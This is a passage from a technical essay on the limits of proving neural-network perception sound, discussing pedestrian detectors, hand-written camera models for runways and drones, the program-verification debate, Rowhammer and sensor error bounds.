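A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance of it correctly. Questions about a fixed network's outputs are decidable, because there are finitely many images and a computer with unlimited time could run the network on all of them. Questions about a closed loop can be undecidable in general, since positions vary continuously and a run may have no time limit. Over-approximation can still settle particular cases, as it did for the Cessna.

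The amount of computation required is a more practical obstacle. Checking 256^1,800,000 images one at a time is infeasible, so verifiers analyze whole sets of images at once. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that the resulting guarantees often depend on simplified assumptions or computationally intensive procedures. Faster computers and better algorithms reduce this problem.

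Even a verifier that could instantly and correctly answer any formal question about a network could not supply a missing premise. To check whether the network reports "pedestrian" for every image of a pedestrian, it would need a definition of that set of images. If we supply the labelled images and small variations on them, the answer covers only those. If we supply the images that the network itself calls pedestrians, the answer is yes for any network. Defining the right set requires facts about the scene, the camera and the concept, which the verifier cannot work out from the network's weights.

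Every proof about a physical machine, including proofs about ordinary software and sensors, lacks a premise of this kind to some extent. The premise is much harder to supply for open scenes and concepts like "pedestrian".

Finally, the claim may be false. If M(s) contains only the intended symbol, strict soundness is false for nearly any real detector. Zhang and colleagues adapted a standard detector to find pedestrians, and it had a miss rate of 10.27% on the Caltech data, when the best reported rate was 9.6%. Both figures are averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image, and they exclude heavily occluded people. Better detectors miss fewer pedestrians, but a single miss refutes a claim about every state. No technique can prove a false claim, so whatever replaces the soundness proof has to prove less. It might permit more reports, cover fewer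 states, bound the frequency of errors or rely on checks while the car is driving.

### When two states give the same image

Some errors do not depend on how good the network is. Suppose two world states have different intended symbols but can produce the same image:

c(s₁, e₁) = c(s₂, e₂) = x and α(s₁) ≠ α(s₂).

To be right in both states, the network would need h(x) = α(s₁) and h(x) = α(s₂). But h(x) is a single symbol, so it is wrong in at least one of the two states. The proof does not depend on h being a neural network, so it also applies to a hand-written program or a person looking at the same picture.

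The pedestrian completely hidden by a van is one such case, and a distant person and mannequin that fill the same few pixels are another. Even the taxiing aircraft has the problem, because its intended symbol changes at 1.6 metres from the centreline. A digital image has finitely many possible values, so as the aircraft drifts sideways, the image stays the same over tiny distances and then jumps. Unless a jump falls at exactly 1.6 metres, some positions on either side of the boundary share an image.

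More sensors or a sequence of frames can distinguish many of these states. A lidar may be able to tell a poster from a person, and earlier frames may show somebody walking behind the van. But the same proof applies if x stands for all the readings together, so the problem remains wherever two states produce the same readings.

A wider M can also help. A sound network can exist exactly when, for each image, the permitted sets of all the states that could have produced it share at least one report, which the network then gives. For the van, suppose M(s₁) = {obstacle} when a pedestrian is behind it and M(s₂) = {obstacle, clear} when nobody is. Both sets contain "obstacle", so reporting an obstacle behind every van is sound. The car then brakes for every parked van, which may be too cautious to be useful. If M(s₂) were {clear}, the sets would share no report and no network could be sound.

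The network could instead report a set of symbols. Write H(x) for this set, and call the report sound if α(s) ∈ H(c(s, e)) for all s and e. The smallest sound choice is

H(x) = {α(s) : c(s, e) = x for some e},

which contains the intended symbol of every state that could have produced the image. For the van it is {pedestrian, no pedestrian}. Reporting both is true in either case, much as "any sign" is true of any integer, and the controller must then act safely whichever symbol is correct. It might slow down as it passes.

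So the identical-image result does not rule out set-valued reports, but the original argument still applies to them, because nobody can compute the smallest sound set without knowing which states could have produced x. Any report that omits a symbol excludes some states, and the engineer has to justify excluding them.

### How researchers have described the gap

Seshia and colleagues have revised their paper twice since 2016. In the 2017 version, they ask of a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, "What is the specification for such a module?" In the 2020 version, they say that formally defining each type of road user is extremely difficult, if not impossible. They also expect that some situations will always lack a provable guarantee, so they want systems that tolerate errors while running. They offer no theorem for either claim. Their paper lists open problems and proposes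 research on each.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "neural-symbolic-physical assurance gap". In its example, a pedestrian is missing from the scene graph that a planner reasons about, so the planner may correctly prove that its path crosses no pedestrian in the graph while a pedestrian stands in the road. The gap also arises if the system turns an uncertain relation into a definite one, or if it translates a planned action into the wrong physical coordinates.

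The two papers differ on how much network size limits verification. In 2020 Seshia and colleagues listed it among the main challenges, citing networks of up to 60 million parameters in their own experiments. Zheng and colleagues report that verifiers now handle realistic networks, particularly those of the size that vehicles and robots use for control and perception. But they add that these results hold for specified sets of inputs, which somebody must still relate to the whole system. They also note that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments. Better verifiers have therefore not supplied the premise that a soundness proof needs.

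Zheng and colleagues expect testing to remain necessary wherever nobody can prove the link to the physical world, and formal proofs to cover the logic once its assumptions are explicit. They want each symbol to carry a record of its uncertainty, its origin and the conditions under which it is valid. If those conditions fail, the perception component should report "unknown", which a controller can treat as the set of all symbols.

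## The unproved link to the physical world in ordinary software and sensors

A sceptic can accept every premise of the argument against soundness proofs and still deny that it shows anything specific to neural networks. Any proof about a machine is a proof about a description of it. Nobody has a formal definition of a brake pad or a memory chip that is guaranteed to match the real one, yet engineers prove things about brakes and computers, and people rely on the results. The sceptic can ask why a missing premise about the physical world should count against a camera and a network if it is tolerable there. Computer scientists were debating how such proofs relate to physical machines long before cars had cameras.

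### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat did not believe the report because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, a possibility its designers had not foreseen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

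According to Smith, designers first model the part of the world they care about, then write a specification and a program in terms of that model. A "proof of correctness" shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Smith prefers to call this "relative consistency", because the program and the specification are both formal descriptions based on the same model. The proof doesn't cover how the model relates to the world, and Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of that relationship. For example, if the model of the sky includes missiles but not the moon, the program can satisfy its specification and still report the moon as an attack.

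Here, s is a sky without missiles, e includes a moon above the horizon, and M(s) contains only "no attack". The designers left the lunar echo out of their implicit C(s), the set of signals the radar might receive in that state. This is the same mistake as leaving the mattress out of a model of the road, though the radar system used no machine learning.

Smith adds that the specification may not express what anyone wanted. Suppose a program must split a number C into factors A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, it may return 1 and 14, which meets the specification. If the programmer then forbids the answer 1, it may return −1 and −14. Simulation can't test the model against the world, because the simulator is also written in terms of the model. Only use in the real setting can do that, and Smith regards a proof as "at best added insurance" on top of that experience.

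On Smith's view, however, the link from model to world can be stronger in some domains than in others. He expects modelling to work best in "systematic" domains, such as warehouse inventories or the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport, where people have already fixed the relevant objects and properties. It works much worse for anything involving negotiation or human intentions.

### Fetzer and the verifiers

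The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". We can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events in a machine, and we learn how physical things behave only from experience.

His main target was Hoare, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Versions of this remark that circulated in the debate left out the words "in any given environment". The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out the omission, but restoring the words did not settle the debate because, as the logician Jon Barwise replied, "environment" could mean either the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

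In *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since verification researchers did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware, and that the same reasoning would condemn most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. One signatory, Nancy Leveson, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is very close to what Smith had said.

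Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) reports two other replies that were more useful. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) conceded that a physical AND gate, a circuit meant to output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, does not always behave like the corresponding mathematical function. But they thought the gap small enough to ignore, and said that denying any relation between the two would make physical science impossible. Dobson and Randell held that a proof rules out certain kinds of error, but that the claim "this program will execute correctly" can only be falsified, never proved.

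Barwise thought that both sides were confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. A theorem about the model applies to the machine to the extent that the model fits. The fit is unusually good for computers because people built them and understand how they work. But Barwise distinguished the correctness of a program, meaning that it carries out its algorithm, from the correctness of a computer system, meaning that it does its job in the world. The second requires a model of the system's surroundings and users as well, and he wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

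This weakens the sceptic's objection considerably. Bevier and his co-authors defended a small gap between a gate and its mathematical description, and their defence does not cover the gap between a street and a description of it. Fetzer (1990) also came to treat the matter as one of degree. He allowed that purely formal assessment might be enough for Nintendo games but not for radiation therapy, where only testing could show that the system performs as intended.

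### Is a perception network a recognition rule?

The requirements engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson studied how formal terms get attached to things in the world. According to Zave, the message of their paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) is that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". They call this attachment a designation. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which draws on that paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what an atomic formal term means when the term refers to the environment.

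Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example

Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y.

The left side is a formal term, and the right side is a recognition rule that people use to decide whether the term applies. A rule that used the phrase "natural mother" would leave surrogacy cases undecided. No wording removes every doubtful case, so the rule only has to be good enough for the setting where the system will work. "b is a bird" may be good enough for a children's zoo but not for research on evolution.

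Once the terms have designations, one can reason with them. In Jackson's scheme, facts about the environment E and a specification S of the machine must together entail the requirement R. For example, a lift should stop level with a floor. A sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor is switched off. If the machine cuts the motor as soon as the sensor turns on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. The deduction is certain, but it relies on two distances that somebody has to measure for that particular lift. Jackson warns that the conclusion can't be more accurate than the link between the terms and the things they denote.

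Jackson advises using few terms and picking those that people can recognise most reliably. "Flight" is a bad choice for an airline system, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. Take-offs and landings are much clearer, and he uses them to define a "trip".

A designation fixes what a term means. A perception network, like a learned recognition rule, takes in something from the world and decides whether the term applies, but the network can be wrong. Jackson illustrates the difference with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. It was required to show "shut" if and only if the valve was shut.

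The network is more like the indicator. The designation is the annotators' instructions for whom to count as a pedestrian. The network was trained to imitate people who apply those instructions, and that it succeeds is a separate claim about the world. Treating the network's output as the designation would repeat the mistake of defining "far" as whatever the network reports as far.

Jackson defines a doubtful term using clearer ones, such as defining a trip by its take-offs and landings. This method is hard to apply to "pedestrian" because nobody has yet found clearer terms to define it with.

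### A diagram that commutes within a tolerance

Designations link single terms to the world. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, extend the idea to systems that change, and ask what has to be true for a piece of matter to carry out a calculation. Their account compares two routes to the same place:

- Start with a physical system, describe it abstractly, and calculate what the description should become.
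- Let the physical system run, and describe the state in which it ends up.

The diagram commutes well enough if the descriptions produced by the two routes differ by less than some tolerance ε, which depends on the purpose. For example, when a computer adds the binary numbers 01 and 10, the first route is arithmetic, which gives 11. The second route encodes the numbers as voltages, lets the circuit run and reads the final voltages as digits. A user who trusts that the routes agree can use the circuit's answer without doing the arithmetic.

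This resembles the conditions for a sound abstract model, and Horsman and colleagues themselves note the resemblance to abstract interpretation. In abstract interpretation both levels are mathematical, so a proof can connect them, but in their diagram the lower level is the physical object itself, and the step from object to description is not a mathematical function. Experiments therefore have to establish that the diagram commutes, and they can do so only for the kinds of situation they cover. The experiments also depend on a theory of the measuring apparatus. In 2011, for example, the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light because of a badly connected cable.

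The notation in earlier sections hides this step because it treats the world state s as a mathematical object, such as a pair of numbers for an aircraft's position and heading. Before anyone can apply α to s, someone has to represent the real aircraft as those two numbers. This is easy for a taxiing aircraft with a good survey instrument, but for a street, finding a mathematical representation is most of the problem.

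A later paper, *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026), applies the diagram to thermostats and other controllers. A room's temperature keeps changing while the thermostat works out its response, so the routes can agree only approximately. In a closed loop, the controller can correct the error after the next reading, but this assumes that the sensor responds to the true temperature. A network that keeps placing an aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline gives the controller the same error each time.

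### Voltages, bits and Rowhammer

The bit is probably the most widely trusted abstraction of a physical thing. The voltage on a wire varies continuously, but engineers describe it as 0 or 1. In TTL, a classic family of 5-volt chips, a sending chip must produce at least 2.4 volts for a 1 and at most 0.4 volts for a 0. A receiving chip must accept 2.0 volts or more as a 1 and 0.8 volts or less as a 0. Electrical noise of up to 0.4 volts therefore can't change the bit.

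The abstraction function has no defined value between 0.8 and 2.0 volts, so designers build circuits to avoid reading voltages in that range. A clock signal makes each chip read its inputs only after the voltages have had time to settle. Each gate also restores the signal by responding to a 1 that arrives at 2.1 volts as it would to a full 1, so small errors do not build up through a long chain of gates. However, a circuit may read an outside signal that has its own timing halfway through a change, and the circuit can then hover between 0 and 1 for a while. Engineers can make this extremely rare but cannot eliminate it.

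Engineers trust the bit for several reasons. The physics of a transistor involves a manageable number of quantities, manufacturers test chips at extremes of temperature and supply voltage, and the same few circuits have worked correctly an enormous number of times. Most importantly, engineers designed the circuit to fit the abstraction, whereas they cannot redesign a street so that everything on it is clearly either a pedestrian or not.

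The usual abstraction of memory, in which reading one address leaves all the others unchanged, failed in DRAM as manufacturers packed cells closer together. DRAM is the main memory of most computers. It stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Opening one row of cells slightly disturbs its neighbours, and a program that opens the same row repeatedly can drain a neighbouring cell until its bit flips, a fault called Rowhammer. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim et al., 2014) reports such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested, in some cases with as few as 139,000 accesses. At roughly 50 nanoseconds each, those accesses take about 7 milliseconds, well within one refresh interval.

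In the terms of Clarke and colleagues, the real memory had a step with no matching step in the model. A proof that one program can't alter another's data no longer applied to the chip, though it was still valid for the model. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google showed that an ordinary program could use the bit flips to take control of a Linux computer. Manufacturers added circuits that refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows, but in 2020 Frigo and colleagues reported that bits in 13 of 42 newer modules still flipped under more complex access patterns.

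Rowhammer partly supports the sceptic, because it shows that even the best-tested physical premise can be false in a way its tests did not cover. But researchers could then describe in one sentence what the tests had missed, and measure how many memory accesses it took to cause the failure. When a detector misses a pedestrian, by contrast, it is often hard to say which other pedestrians it will miss.

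### An altimeter and an image network

A sensor is a closer comparison to learned perception than a memory chip is. A radar altimeter sends a radio signal to the ground and measures how long the echo takes to return. The height is half the delay times the speed of light. At 100 metres the delay is about 667 nanoseconds, and a timing error of 1 nanosecond shifts the reading by 15 centimetres. The main sources of error are few and physical: cable delay, electronic noise, temperature, the aircraft's tilt and the kind of ground below.

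This lets engineers reason about heights they have not tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they calibrate an altimeter every 10 metres and never find an error above 20 centimetres. Suppose also that the physics of the device limits the change in error to 1 centimetre per metre of height. Every height in the calibrated range is within 5 metres of a tested one, so the error is at most 20 + 5 = 25 centimetres. M(s) can then be the set of readings within 25 centimetres of the true height. The bound at untested heights depends on the limit on how fast the error changes, which comes from understanding the device.

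A camera and a network have no comparable limit. Verifiers can often bound how much a network's output changes when its pixel values change, but the argument also requires knowing how the pixels change when the aircraft moves, and that depends on c. A shift of a few centimetres may bring the sun's reflection on a wet patch into view and alter thousands of pixels. There are also many more conditions to cover. Testing three factors at ten levels each takes 1,000 combinations, while testing twelve takes a trillion. For images, it is unclear how many factors to test or which ones to choose.

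The altimeter's error model also has limits. On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when its left altimeter began to show −8 feet at an altitude of 1,950 feet. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The crew did not recover in time, and nine people died. No calibration curve includes an error of almost 2,000 feet. The 25-centimetre bound applies only to a working altimeter, so somebody has to assume or check that it is working.

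A well-tested network might be wrong less often than a trusted sensor. If an altimeter gave a badly wrong height once in 100,000 flights and a camera system did so once in a million, passengers would be safer with the camera, even if people understood little about the network. I think this argument is correct as far as it goes. Soundness is a means to safety, and engineers already trust many sensors largely because of their service record.

 

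The argument depends on knowing the two rates. An altimeter's record over millions of flights predicts its performance on the next flight fairly well, because the echo works in much the same way at every airport. A network's record predicts its performance only if the new scenes resemble the old ones in the features that affect its output, and those features are usually unknown. Redundancy also helps less with networks. At Amsterdam the right-hand altimeter was working correctly, so comparing the two altimeters could have exposed the fault. Two copies of one network are likely to make the same mistake on the same scene, which is one reason to keep a simpler sensor as a fallback.

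### What published guarantees assume

If physical premises are unavoidable, researchers can at least write them down. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examined how often researchers do so for cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft. The paper defines an assumption by its role in an inference: if the guarantee holds for the model, and the assumptions hold for this model and this real system together, then the guarantee holds for the real system. This definition makes Smith's missing right-hand relationship an explicit condition that someone could test.

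A review of 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by type. An assumption could have several labels.

| Type of assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Modelling, such as the choice of abstraction and its validity | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other agents and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical, such as dynamics, timing and starting states | 18.7% |
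| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the labels. Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees of performance or feasibility. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare everywhere. Li and colleagues found some good examples, including a safety proof that holds only if at most a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length. They ask other researchers to state similar limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and to report how the guarantee changes when those limits are relaxed.

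The percentages are only a rough guide. The researchers labelled the papers by hand, and they warn that some assumptions about sensing may have been counted under the broad "abstraction" label. Their search favoured papers with explicit guarantees and probably under-represents work on perception. Authors may also have left out some premises to fit a page limit. Still, the survey suggests that the link most in doubt for learned perception is among those that authors describe least.

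### World models in guaranteed-safe AI

The same link is in question in a much more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world; a specification of acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The co-authors include Seshia, whose work supplied much of the argument that such models are hard to write.

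With the phrase "relative to the world model", the paper concedes Smith's point, and it ranks world models by how much assurance they could give. A trained black-box simulator ranks low. A probabilistic causal model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model formally verified to be a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics ranks higher still.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs concern symbols rather than the physical world. He expects them to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. A defender of formal verification can reply that an over-approximate world model is enough for safety, but the model must then include events its designers may overlook, such as the moonrise that the early-warning radar at Thule reported as a missile attack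 in 1960.

Even the model derived from physics would leave perception without a description of the scenes a car will meet or a definition of "pedestrian".

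## Proving perception correct inside a hand-written model of scene and camera

An engineer can easily write a complete description of a straight road with three painted lines and nothing on it, though nobody can do this for a real street. With a description of a simple camera as well, the engineer has a model that contains every definition a soundness proof needs. The engineer can then prove a network correct for every scene in that model.

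### A road with three lines

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, present what they call the first proof of this kind. Earlier verifiers could show that a network's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly, but a stable answer can still be wrong. To prove answers correct, Yang and Rinard needed to specify the right answer for every image.

The specification's state space is the set of all camera positions of interest. The camera is at a fixed height of 20 units, where one unit is roughly 5 centimetres. Its sideways offset from the centreline ranges from −40 to 40 units, and its viewing angle from −60 to 60 degrees. The observation process c turns each position into a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels by following a ray from each pixel to whatever it hits. The sky has brightness 0, the road 0.3, the centreline 0.7 and the side lines 1. Nothing else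 varies, so e is not needed and the image is c(s). A small network estimates the offset and the angle from the image.

Several positions can give the same image, so an image x has a set of possible true values,

T(x) = {α(s) : c(s) = x},

where α(s) is the offset or the angle. This is the smallest sound set-valued report from the discussion of identical images. The network's error on x is the distance from h(x) to the farthest member of T(x). Finding T(x) for a given image would mean working backwards through the camera. Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, works forwards from the positions instead:

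1. Divide the state space into small tiles that together cover all of it.
2. For each tile, find the range [l, u] of true values.
3. For each tile, compute a bounding box, which is a range of brightness for every pixel, wide enough to contain every image the camera can take from that tile.
4. With a solver, find a range [l′, u′] that contains every output the network can give on images in the box.
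5. The error in that tile is at most max(u′ − l, u − l′).

Suppose the true offset in a tile lies between 10 and 12 and the network's output lies between 9.5 and 12.8. The network can overestimate by at most 12.8 − 10 = 2.8 and underestimate by at most 12 − 9.5 = 2.5, so the error is at most 2.8. The largest actual error may be smaller, because the network may not output 12.8 when the true offset is 10. Even a perfect network, with outputs from 10 to 12, would get a bound of 2 on this tile, so useful bounds require small tiles.

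The bound is sound if four conditions hold:

- every image that the camera can produce comes from some tile;
- for every image x and every true value y in T(x), some tile that can produce x has a range [l, u] containing y;
- each box contains all the images from its tile;
- each output range contains all the network's outputs on its box.

Let x be any image and y any possible true value for it. By the second condition, some tile can produce x and has l ≤ y ≤ u. By the third and fourth, x lies in that tile's box and l′ ≤ h(x) ≤ u′. The distance between h(x) and y is then at most max(u′ − l, u − l′), so the largest such bound over all tiles holds for every x and y.

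Step 3 is easy for this road. As the camera moves within a tile, the ray through a given pixel sweeps over a patch of the road. Brightness depends only on how far to the side a point lies, so the program needs to find just the leftmost and rightmost points of the patch. The ray reaches them when the camera is at a corner of the tile or when the ray points straight across the road.

Yang and Rinard used tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, giving 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles. For each tile, they solved four optimisation problems to find the largest and smallest offset and angle that the network could report. This took about 15 hours on 40 processors. They proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and that the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. In 99% of the state space, the offset error is below 2.65 units.

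The bounds of 12.66 units and 7.13 degrees are fairly tight, since Yang and Rinard found actual errors as large as 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees when they sampled positions within the tiles. The network is sound on this road if M(s) contains every estimate whose error is within these bounds, but a controller would then have to be safe even when its estimate was 63 centimetres off.

### Writing the camera as a network

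Tiler bounds one report at a time, but for an aircraft one would like to prove something about the whole landing approach. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) do this in *NNLander-VeriF* by rewriting the camera as a neural network whose weights they set by hand.

The model's runway consists of two parallel lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, and its camera takes black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. A pixel is on if one of the lines crosses any of its four edges. Two line segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, which can be tested by comparing signs. Two numbers a and b have the same sign when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0). Many neural networks are built from units that compute max(a, 0), so a network can carry out the whole test. For each runway line, this takes 68 of these units per pixel, or 17,408 for the full image.

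Perspective is harder, because the camera divides by distance, which a network of this type cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines would appear in the picture. They then join the camera network to the controller, a trained network that turns images directly into pitch commands. The combined network maps state to command, and existing verifiers can handle it. It never outputs a symbol such as "2 metres left", so the proof needs no α.

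To analyse the loop, they divide the state space into 16³ = 4,096 cubes. They first find how far the command may vary within a cube before the aircraft could reach a specified unsafe state, and then use a verifier to check that the controller stays within that margin. The first stage took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds for each margin they tried, and the second averaged 76 seconds per cube. At that rate, all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours. The paper shows timings for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500, and reports that the controller met the requirement. The search covers 20 steps, or two seconds of flight at the paper's sampling rate.

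### A drone in a scene of triangles

Computer graphics describes much richer scenes with coloured triangles. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use such scenes to verify a drone that follows a road. About every 33 milliseconds, the drone's network takes a 49-by-49-pixel colour image and outputs left, straight or right. The drone must reach a target region without hitting any triangle.

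The method divides space into invariant regions, sets of positions from which the camera takes the same image. Identical images were an obstacle when a network had to distinguish two states, but here they help because the network gives the same command throughout a region. Running it once per region is therefore enough, regardless of its inner workings.

Invariant regions are smaller in scenes with more corners. With this drone's camera, one pixel covers about 15 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, so the drone can move sideways by up to that much before a given corner of a triangle enters the next pixel. With hundreds of corners, some corner changes pixel after a much smaller movement.

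Most of the experiments covered starting positions within a cube 1 centimetre wide, a millionth of a cubic metre, with a target about 10 metres ahead. With some grouping of regions, the tool proved a scene of 36 edges safe in 3 minutes and one of 636 edges safe in 28 minutes. At 786 edges it failed on the full cube but succeeded on a quarter of it in 16 minutes.

To handle larger scenes, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace the exact images with interval images. An interval image gives each pixel a range of red, green and blue values. If X is the set of images visible from a region and I is the interval image computed for it, their first theorem is

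X ⊆ γ(I),

which has the same form as the condition in the sign example.

Suppose a red triangle stands in front of a green one. If the red triangle covers a pixel from every position in the region, the pixel's range contains only red. If it covers the pixel from only some positions, the range must also include green and the white background. The smallest ranges that contain all three colours also contain blue, which never appears at that pixel. A verifier then finds every command the network could give on the interval image, and the tool moves the region according to those commands. If the moved region hits a triangle, the tool splits it into smaller pieces to check whether the collision is real.

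This method proved safety in scenes with tens of thousands of edges, where the earlier tool did not finish. A scene of trees with 9,987 edges took 39 minutes, a warehouse with 50,376 edges took 36 hours, and a model of London with 68,400 edges took 82 hours. The flights were only 6.5 to 10.5 metres long, and when the researchers moved the target to 25.5 metres, none of five runs had produced an answer after 20 hours.

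### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Newer work extends these models. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, build images from geometric transformations whose effects they can bound, and compute sound limits on the states a visual controller can reach in standard control problems. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives a formula from camera position to pixel values and uses it to check whether a runway classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves. Its case study found weaknesses in the classifier. A successful check would show that the answer is stable, which is less than Yang and Rinard proved.

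Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, return to the hand-set camera network. Their camera looks at a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign, and can vary in all six numbers that describe its position and orientation. They train a second network to recover those six numbers and prove that its error is at most

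(d + η)(L_c L_h + 1) + ε.

Here d is the greatest distance between two camera positions that give the same image, η is the spacing of a grid of test positions, and ε is the largest error on that grid. L_c limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and L_h limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. The same reasoning bounded the radar altimeter's error between tested heights, but here the written camera model provides the limit that real cameras lack.

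Two of these quantities are questionable. Santa Cruz and colleagues estimate d from a finite sample of positions, which can miss the worst pair, so their estimate can be too low but never too high. Strictly, no finite L_c exists for a black-and-white image, because a pixel flips from 0 to 1 at an exact position, and images taken from two arbitrarily close positions can therefore differ by a whole pixel. The proof would instead need a limit on how many pixels can change over a distance of d + η.

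Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, compute a set of possible camera positions directly from the image, without training a network to estimate the position. In advance, they divide the possible positions into boxes and work out which pixels the target could turn on from each box. When an image arrives, they discard every box from which it could not have been taken and trim the rest. They prove that the resulting set contains the true position.

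They tested this on 138 real images of a road sign, taken with a camera that responds to changes in brightness, which makes it good at detecting edges. The computed set of positions contained the true position every time. On lightly cleaned images, the set covered 1.17% of the possible range on average and took about 2 seconds to compute. The guarantee allows for noise in up to 1% of the pixels, a limit the researchers chose from experience, and assumes that noise never erases the sign's edges. The test is encouraging because it checks the optical model against a real camera. But even if the images were independent, 138 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

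### What the theorems cover

The results have different scopes, and each holds only inside its model:

| Work | The guarantee covers | The model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Rinard | every offset and angle in the stated range, on one road | other camera heights, changes in light, anything else on the road |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | every run from the chosen starting states, for a limited number of steps | image noise, wind, everything except two runway lines |
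| Habeeb and colleagues, invariant regions | every flight from the starting region to the target, in one scene | turning of the camera, moving objects |
| Habeeb and colleagues, interval images | the same, for larger scenes | the same |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues, error bound | every position in a bounded region where the target is fully visible and alone in the image | large obstructions, overall changes in light |
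| Ladner and colleagues | every position in a bounded region, if noise stays within its limit and spares the edges | bad weather, tampering with the target, more than one object |

None of these models includes glare, dirt on the lens or skid marks, except where their effects happen to stay within a noise limit. The triangle scenes can contain any fixed object, but only if someone thought to put it in.

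Write c₀ for the hand-written camera and S₀ for the modelled states. Yang and Rinard's result then has the form

h(c₀(s)) ∈ M(s) for all s in S₀,

whereas soundness for the real system requires h(c(s, e)) ∈ M(s) for all s and e. Tiler does allow some difference between the two cameras. Its bound holds for every image in a tile's box, including images that c₀ cannot produce, so it also covers a real photograph that lies in the box for its true position. In practice, though, the boxes are too narrow for this. The top half of every modelled image is sky with a brightness of exactly 0, so a single grey pixel of real sky puts a photograph outside every box. An engineer could allow the sky any brightness and run the solver again, but the error bounds would probably grow.

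### Why adding detail is expensive

The missing features could be added to the state, but each new dimension multiplies the number of tiles by its number of divisions. Yang and Rinard's two dimensions took 15 hours. If camera height also varied, over 100 values, the same machines would need 1,500 hours, or about two months, assuming each tile took as long as before. Adding camera tilt, with another 100 values, would raise this to 17 years. One straight skid mark takes about six numbers to describe: two for its position, and one each for its length, width, direction and darkness. With only ten values for each, the original 15 hours would become about 1,700 years, and a real runway has many skid marks.

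Larger tiles reduce the count but give wider boxes and looser bounds, and they do not always save time. In Yang and Rinard's experiments, tiles wider than 0.2 took longer in total because each optimisation problem became much harder. Habeeb and colleagues split regions only where a proof fails, which avoids much unnecessary work but does not remove the problem, as the long flights show. Yang and Rinard expect their method to suit problems with few dimensions and an observation process that can be modelled precisely.

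### Building a world that fits the model

These methods prove soundness relative to an explicit optical model. The proof covers every state in the model without sampling, except that it relies on any constants the researchers estimated. The guarantee extends to the real camera only if its images stay within the sets the model allows.

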